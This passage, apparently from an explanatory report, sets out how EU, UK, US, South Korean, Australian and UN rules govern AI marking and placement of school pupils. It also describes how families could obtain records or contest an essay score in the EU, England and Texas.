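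A final exam grade is probably significant enough to qualify, and a single practice task almost certainly isn't. It is harder to say whether a decision is "solely" automated if somebody approves the result. Guidance that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 requires more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A teacher who confirms 30 machine grades in a minute can't have considered the essays, even though she has the authority to change the grades.

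A 2023 judgment by the Court of Justice may extend Article 22 to some decisions that people formally make. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for each applicant, and banks decided whether to lend. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a testing company could be making the decision about algebra if schools almost always follow its score. No court seems to have applied the ruling to a school yet.

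Two other judgments would help a family find out what happened. In the Nowak case of 2017, the court held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, so the candidate can ask for copies but can't use the right to correct personal data to change a wrong answer afterwards. In a 2025 case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people subject to an automated decision must get an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, not just a complex formula. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

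These rights are strongest when nobody has looked at the result. If a teacher reads the essay carefully and still accepts a bad score, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, the AI Act's right to an explanation also covers decisions with a person involved, so it fills part of this gap.

### England's rule on sole markers

England has no general AI law like the EU's, but its exam rules are stricter in that AI may not be the only marker of a student's work. Ofqual wrote to all the exam boards in September 2023 to tell them this. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that it feared bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair.

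The requirement for human judgement comes from Ofqual's definition of an assessor. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the exam board Gateway Qualifications, quotes the definition as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" by using criteria to judge what a learner has achieved. The requirement also covers work that schools mark themselves for a qualification.

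Ofqual hasn't specified how much of the marking a person must do. Someone who approves a machine's marks without reading the answers probably doesn't meet the definition, because she hasn't judged the work against any criteria. An examiner who reads every answer but sees the machine's mark first probably does, even though that mark may influence her own. Ofqual doesn't count a program as AI if experts set all its marking rules in advance, so simple software can still mark a question whose answer is "oxygen".

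Ofqual published a new version of its AI policy on 16 July 2026. Its regulatory approach remains the same, according to an Ofqual notice reproduced in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* by BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children. The new version describes how exam boards may use AI and how students' use of it affects assessment. Six months earlier, Ofqual had called AI promising for checking marking and training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking.

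The exam technology industry wants to adopt AI faster. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association welcomes the new policy and argues that the next task is to build the evidence and confidence needed to adopt AI at scale. Ofqual's position also depends on evidence, so the two don't directly conflict, but the association treats wider adoption as the goal.

Ofqual regulates qualifications and national tests, but not homework, class tests or the choice of maths set. A school in England could therefore let software make decisions like the one about Leah's algebra course without breaking Ofqual's rule, though general data protection law would still apply.

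The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the new rules have allowed organisations to make significant decisions without human involvement in more circumstances than before. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health. These could apply to a program that used a pupil's record of dyslexia to choose her set.

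UK law defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". An organisation must consider how far profiling produced the decision, so a teacher's signature under a recommendation may not be enough. In practice, a British school can automate a decision and offer human review afterwards, whereas an EU school would first need consent, a contract or a specific law.

### What American parents can see and correct

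The main federal law on pupils' records in the United States is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, which applies to schools that receive federal education funding. Schools must let parents inspect their child's education records within 45 days of a request and must respond to reasonable requests to explain them. These rights pass to the pupil at 18.

Under FERPA, an education record is a record that relates directly to a pupil and that the school, or somebody acting for it, keeps. An adaptive learning system's records of a school's pupils will often qualify, even if the company stores them. Leah's parents could probably have asked for the program's record of her work that spring and learned that she had spent months on old fractions. But FERPA doesn't require the school to tell them that software chose her lessons, so they would have needed some other reason to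 ask.

An LLM's suggested grade is less likely to count as an education record. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the grades pupils gave each other's work were not education records, at least until the teacher collected and recorded them. If Leah's teacher changed the suggested 3 to a 4 and recorded only the 4, the 3 might never become a record that her parents could see.

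Parents can also ask a school to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement to the file. Parents can use this procedure to correct a 5 that somebody typed as a 3, but not to argue that an essay deserved a 5, because the federal government and the courts interpret the right as covering only the accuracy of records. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that families can't sue a school for breaking FERPA. They can, however, complain to the US Department of Education.

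### American state rules

FERPA doesn't limit the use of AI for grading, so any limits have to come from states and school districts. One of the most direct is Oklahoma's 2026 law on AI in schools, Senate Bill 1734, which prohibits using AI as the primary basis for a grade or a placement.

People will disagree about what "primary" means. If Leah's maths grade and her computer-marked test each counted for half, it is hard to tell whether the test was the primary basis. The answer might also differ between pupils, since the computer score decides the outcome for a pupil whose teacher's grade is borderline. The computer might not have used AI, because a program can mark multiple-choice answers with a simple key.

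The text of Illinois's Senate Bill 416 rules out AI scores where scoring requires professional judgement. This rule would be easier to apply to an essay, which clearly needs such judgement, than to a short science answer. It also avoids having to determine how much weight the AI had. But it would exclude AI from essay scoring even if tests showed that the AI made fewer mistakes than people. Oklahoma's wording would still allow a teacher to use the AI's score as one piece of evidence.

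A 2025 Ohio law gave school districts until July 2026 to adopt a policy on AI. Parents can consult their district's policy, but requiring districts to have one doesn't by itself guarantee that a person reads students' essays.

### South Korea, Australia and the United Nations

South Korea's rule is broader than the EU's draft guidelines. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lists the assessment of pupils from early childhood to the end of secondary school as a "high-impact" use. The list doesn't distinguish between summative and formative assessment. Organisations that provide high-impact systems must manage the risks, arrange human oversight and plan how to explain results as far as is technically possible. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will interpret these duties.

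Australia relies on guidance, in the form of a national framework for generative AI in schools that its education ministers agreed in 2023. Under the framework, teachers should stay in control of decisions, and people affected by an AI tool should be told about it and have a chance to question its output. Families gain no new legal claim if a school doesn't offer them that chance.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child binds every UN member except the United States. In 2021, the committee that monitors it issued General Comment No. 25, on children's rights in the digital environment. The comment calls on governments to set standards for educational technology and warns that automated decisions can discriminate if they rely on biased data. It also calls for complaint procedures that are free, prompt and suitable for children.

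Few exam systems fully meet that last standard. England's exam boards charge for a review of marking unless the grade changes, even though the United Kingdom has ratified the convention. The comment itself isn't binding, so a family can cite it to support an argument but usually can't win a case with it alone.

### Contesting the same essay in three places

Suppose a 16-year-old gets a low score for an essay in an exam, and her parents believe that a machine misjudged it.

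In an EU country, the student and her family could start by requesting her data. The exam body normally has a month to send them the essay, the scores and any comments. If nobody with real authority looked at the score, they could ask for a human review under Article 22 of the GDPR. Otherwise, they would have to use the country's ordinary exam appeal. From December 2027, the exam body would also have to tell the student that it had used a high-risk system, and the family could ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act without the current doubt about when that article applies.

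The parents could also complain to the data protection authority about breaches of the GDPR, and to the national authority for the AI Act about breaches of that law. Either complaint could expose a problem that affects thousands of pupils, but an ordinary exam appeal is the more direct way to get one essay marked again.

In England, the exam board would have broken Ofqual's rules if a machine alone had marked the essay. The family would normally go through the school, which can obtain the marked script and request a review. The pupil has to agree, because her grade can go down as well as up. The reviewer corrects marking errors but doesn't change a reasonable mark just because the reviewer would have preferred a different one. If the school refuses to request a review, the family can use the school's internal appeals procedure.

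After the review, the school can appeal to the exam board and then to Ofqual, which checks whether the board followed the proper procedures but doesn't re-mark the essay. A data request would help less than in the EU, because British law lets exam boards withhold a candidate's answers, though not the examiner's comments. The student therefore has to get the marked script through the school.

In Texas, parents are entitled to see a copy of each state test their child has taken. They can then ask the school district to request a rescore, unless the state has already done one because the pupil was one point below the next performance level. They may have to pay a $50 fee, but the score cannot go down, as it can in England. FERPA gives parents access to the records but does not entitle them to a different judgement of the essay.

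The Texas route would be different if her own teacher had used an LLM to grade the essay. State law makes a teacher's grade final unless it is arbitrary, erroneous or inconsistent with the district's grading policy. The school board decides whether one of these exceptions applies, and parents generally can't appeal its decision. If the teacher copied the grade from a chatbot without reading the essay, parents could argue that the grade is arbitrary, but they would first have to find out.

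None of these procedures fits Leah's case, because a maths program that repeats old lessons doesn't issue a result that anyone could appeal against. Her parents' best option in all three places would be to request the program's records and take them to her teacher before the placement test.
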